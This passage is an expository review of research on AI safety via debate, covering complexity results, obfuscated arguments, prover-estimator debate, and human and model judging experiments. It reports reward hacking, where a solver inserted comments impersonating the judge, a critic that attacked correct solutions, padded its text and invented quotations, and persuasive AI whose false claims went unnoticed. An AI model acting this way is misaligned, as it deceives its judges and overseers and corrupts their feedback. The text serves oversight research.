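If South chooses at random, its expected score falls from 0.67 to 0.56. Sound arguments never rule out the true combination, so further arguments would leave South with fewer wrong combinations to choose from. But the simulated debates can stop at any time, and a debater can easily be worse off when they do.

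Agreement does not reliably indicate progress toward the truth. *Cross-Issue Solidarity and Truth Convergence in Opinion Dynamics* (2017) simulates people who influence each other's opinions without exchanging arguments, and gives the truth the same influence as one extra person. Greater consensus did not always bring more people to the truth. The result also depended on how far the truth was from the average opinion.

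In *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, Betz (2021) used language models to simulate groups that argue in English. When the agents only took in existing contributions, confirmation bias and a preference for like-minded agents polarized the group. When they also wrote new contributions, the course of the conversation depended mainly on the agents' traits as authors. These results concern polarization, not accuracy, but they suggest that whether a controversy leads a group towards the truth depends heavily on who produces the new arguments, and therefore on what those authors have to gain.

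### Judged debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving AI systems a reason to produce true arguments by making them compete. They wanted a way to train systems on questions that are too hard for a human to judge directly. In judged debate:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
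3. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, a system can answer questions without debating them. Unlike the models in multi-agent debate, the debaters gain nothing by agreeing.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but each debater had a reason to raise the one that helped its case. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have lost by admitting that Alaska was not the best answer. The debaters therefore follow one line of argument rather than list everything relevant to the choice.

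Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the claim as one that researchers have to test in each setting.

### From a large claim to one checkable step

In some cases a lie is easy to refute. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, which is slow for large ranges. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 0 to 63, when there are really 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where he thinks she is lying. They repeat this until only one number is left, and checking whether a single number is prime is fast.

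| Alice's disputed claim | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 contains 19 primes | 0–31: 11; 32–63: 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 contains 8 | 32–47: 4; 48–63: 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 contains 4 | 48–55: 2; 56–63: 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 contains 2 | 48–51: 1; 52–55: 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 contains 1 | 48–49: 1; 50–51: 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 contains 1 | 48: 0; 49: 1 | 49 |

The judge now checks whether 49 is prime. Alice loses because 49 is 7 × 7. Until then, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the disputed total. Alice could not avoid this result, because if a total is false, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must be false too. If she had said 18, she could have answered every challenge truthfully. A debate about a range of a trillion numbers would need only about 40 splits.

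To generalise the example, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If H has to answer alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If Alice supplies a solution *x* for H to check, it can handle those in NP. If Bob can then reply with *y*, Alice wins when

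∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that she has an *x* that satisfies H whatever Bob replies. This gives the class Σ₂ᵖ. More rounds give harder classes. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that H never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need not read the whole debate. For any problem that debate can decide, the number of times the judge must consult the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

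### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could count the primes in each half himself. With less computing power, he might know that Alice was wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing judged debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution.

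Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with another example about primes. Let *x* be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Alice claims that *x* is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't, but does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to find a factor to identify it, and there is no known practical way to do that for numbers this large. If he guesses, he will almost certainly dispute a range about which Alice is right, and lose.

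*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by using protocols that aim to let the honest debater succeed without much more computation than it takes to solve the task, and to keep the number of questions for the human judge fixed however large the task is. For example, a person giving feedback on a contract of any length would read only a few sentences. The results also cover human judges whose answers are partly random.

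In return, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater has to write out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge. The guarantee therefore applies only if such an argument exists and is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that the argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short.

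### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the step-by-step descent but no longer require Bob to find the false step. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns them probabilities of being true, separately and in combination. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process for that subclaim until they reach the lowest level, where a human gives the answer. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong.

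Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true but that one of the ten is false, so the main claim fails. If Alice replies that 90% is too low for one of them, a human immediately judges whether that subclaim is true. Because she cannot tell which subclaim is false, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so her expected gain is zero.

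The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of levels in the descent:

- Completeness: an honest prover can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most Pr(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the proof limits how much more.

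Completeness requires that the honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable. In a ρ-stable argument, if each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs ten subclaims to all be true has ρ = 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

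Soundness does not require stability. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. This could exclude many useful answers, since even a good argument may depend on every step.

The guaranteed payoff can also be very small. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, it is 1/4,096. Distinguishing an honest prover from a dishonest one requires an even smaller η, and the limit on the estimator's computation grows in proportion to 1/η² and exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level.

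An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and corrected it.

All three theoretical approaches allow for random error by the human judge, or the program that replaces the judge, but otherwise treat the judge's answers at the lowest level as true. If the judge is consistently wrong about the final step, the guarantees carry that mistake up to the main conclusion. In the bridge example, a debate might come down to whether the council's website says that the bridge is open, and the judge would correctly answer yes even though the bridge is closed.

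### Gains from a hidden text

Many of the early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. Debaters who have read the passage can help a judge who has not, simply by quoting it. The reviews in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe how the results developed:

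- Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested debates of one or two turns between people. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.
- *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, allowed longer debates in which people quoted the passage and the judge could ask questions. Debate now helped, but not when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.
- Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. Choosing more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate.
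- Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks with no hidden information. On these, a weak language model did not judge debates significantly more accurately than it answered the questions alone.

Several of these studies compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. Researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate, and that in consultancies between people, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But a judge who hears only one adviser, who may have been told to mislead, is at an obvious disadvantage, so these results do not show that debate is better than ordinary advice.

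The hidden passage also makes the gains hard to interpret. A quotation gives the judge new information, so accuracy can improve even if the debaters' reasoning adds nothing, and a good search tool might have helped as much. The same applies to the experiment in Irving and colleagues' original paper, in which the debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify it. With six pixels, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, but all the pixels it received came from the debate.

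### Gains when the judge sees everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a strong model proposes a solution, and another copy decides whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model, which sees the whole problem and the proposed solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. In the no-debate baseline, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. This baseline is fairer than the earlier consultancies because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it did not choose.

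The table shows how debate changed the judge's macro-F1 score, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The coding problems come from programming contests and the logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must find the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
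| Coding | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Coding | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

These gains cannot come from a hidden text. Only in the three successful pairs was the critic better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and in those pairs the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish that these differences explain the gains, especially as the successful pairs were also the most capable.

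An answer and one independent criticism produced nearly all of the benefit. Removing the later exchange of replies, which most dialogue protocols are designed to regulate, made no measurable difference.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people as well as models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge chose the statement that seemed correct, read an exchange and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in debates, and one copy was the adviser in consultancies.

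| Judge | Exchange | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Claude and for people in consultancies were not statistically significant, but the other three were. The result for people is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. The debate group started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the judges' 58.4% accuracy on those was not significantly better than chance.

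Combining the human judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy further.

### Arguments that win for the wrong reasons

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway a judge when both sides have the same evidence. Language models debated who committed the crime in four detective stories. In some versions, one side repeated an early impression, included fallacies, used impressive jargon or added unnecessary length. The side using one of these tricks was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

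The 369 human judges were on average 8.6 percentage points more likely to favour a side if it used one of these tricks. The estimate for each of the four tricks was positive, but none was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models toward the side using the trick and none away from it, so tricks chosen without this test might work less well. They also let only one side use a trick in each debate. If both sides did, their advantages might cancel out, or the judge might be more confused.

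*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong such an advantage could become. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included former world champions, had researched the topics in advance and could win cash bonuses. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

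The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached for the rematch. The average number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

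Those claims had about the same association with persuasion whether or not they were accurate, and people rarely noticed which were inaccurate. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the speaker had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

These conversations show that a human judge is unlikely to notice false claims without help, though they had no opponent and so do not test debate. An opponent could provide that help, but it might not have time to answer 37 claims, and the judge would have to recognise which of its objections were sound. In the surveys that followed up participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this fading matters less for a judge, whose verdict takes effect immediately.

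### Training with debate

When the judge's verdict is used as a training reward, a system can learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about long texts. Their judges, also language models, became more accurate, by about 4% according to the 2025 review of AGI safety. Training models to persuade a judge without an opponent did not improve the judges' accuracy.

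*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems, with no hidden text for the judge to ask about. One Gemini model plays both debaters. As Alice it solves a problem, and as Bob it criticises the solution. The judge, a weaker Gemini model that stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The correct answers are used only to measure the results.

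| What determines Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| the judge, who sees only her solution | 72.6% |
| the judge, who also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| a program that knows the correct answer | 77.3% |

The difference of about two points is modest, but debate also made the training more stable. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because nobody could tell when to stop training on problems without known answers.

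Kenton and colleagues told the critic, Bob, to confirm correct solutions, but Bob's reward was higher when the judge rejected them, so Bob learned to attack nearly every solution, including correct ones. Without a word limit, Bob soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake.

When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply restored much of the lost accuracy. With the normal judge, her reply made no difference, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals. A reply may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge cannot check the criticism.

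In another test, Bob received a reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. He learned to do this very slowly, although separate training showed that he could learn to recognise correct solutions. Recognising the truth was easier than convincing the judge of it, which counts against the hope that truth has a natural advantage in debate. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

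### How much a verdict is worth

The best argument for judged debate is that the alternatives are often worse. A judge who cannot check an answer alone must either rely on the system that produced it or find another system with a reason to look for mistakes. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a solver without a critic learned to manipulate the judge, while adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts useful for much longer. Debate can also reduce a question too large for the judge to a small one that the judge can settle without trusting either debater, as in the dispute over whether 49 is prime.

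The best argument against it is that a critic helps only if it notices the mistake, has a reason to mention it, and can make the judge see it. Two copies of the same model may share a false belief, and then neither will challenge it, much as North and South both trusted the council's website. A debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. If the judge rewards length or confidence, training will teach the debaters to make longer or more confident arguments. These problems could get worse as the debaters become more capable than the judge, because the judge will be able to check fewer of their claims.

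None of the experiments tests the most important case, in which highly capable systems debate a question whose answer nobody knows. Researchers can only measure accuracy on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems or detective stories. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges were wrong about two times in five even after hearing both sides, which suggests caution about extending the results to harder questions.

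A verdict deserves more confidence when the dispute ends in something the judge can check independently, such as a calculation, a quotation or a test result. Glazer and Rubinstein's mistake-free debate had this feature because its speakers could not fake evidence. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing debate on problems with known answers before relying on it elsewhere, to find out whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's objections. If the answer to either question is no, the debate is likely to add work with little benefit. If both answers are yes, the verdict is still evidence and not proof, because the new problems may contain mistakes that neither debater can see.
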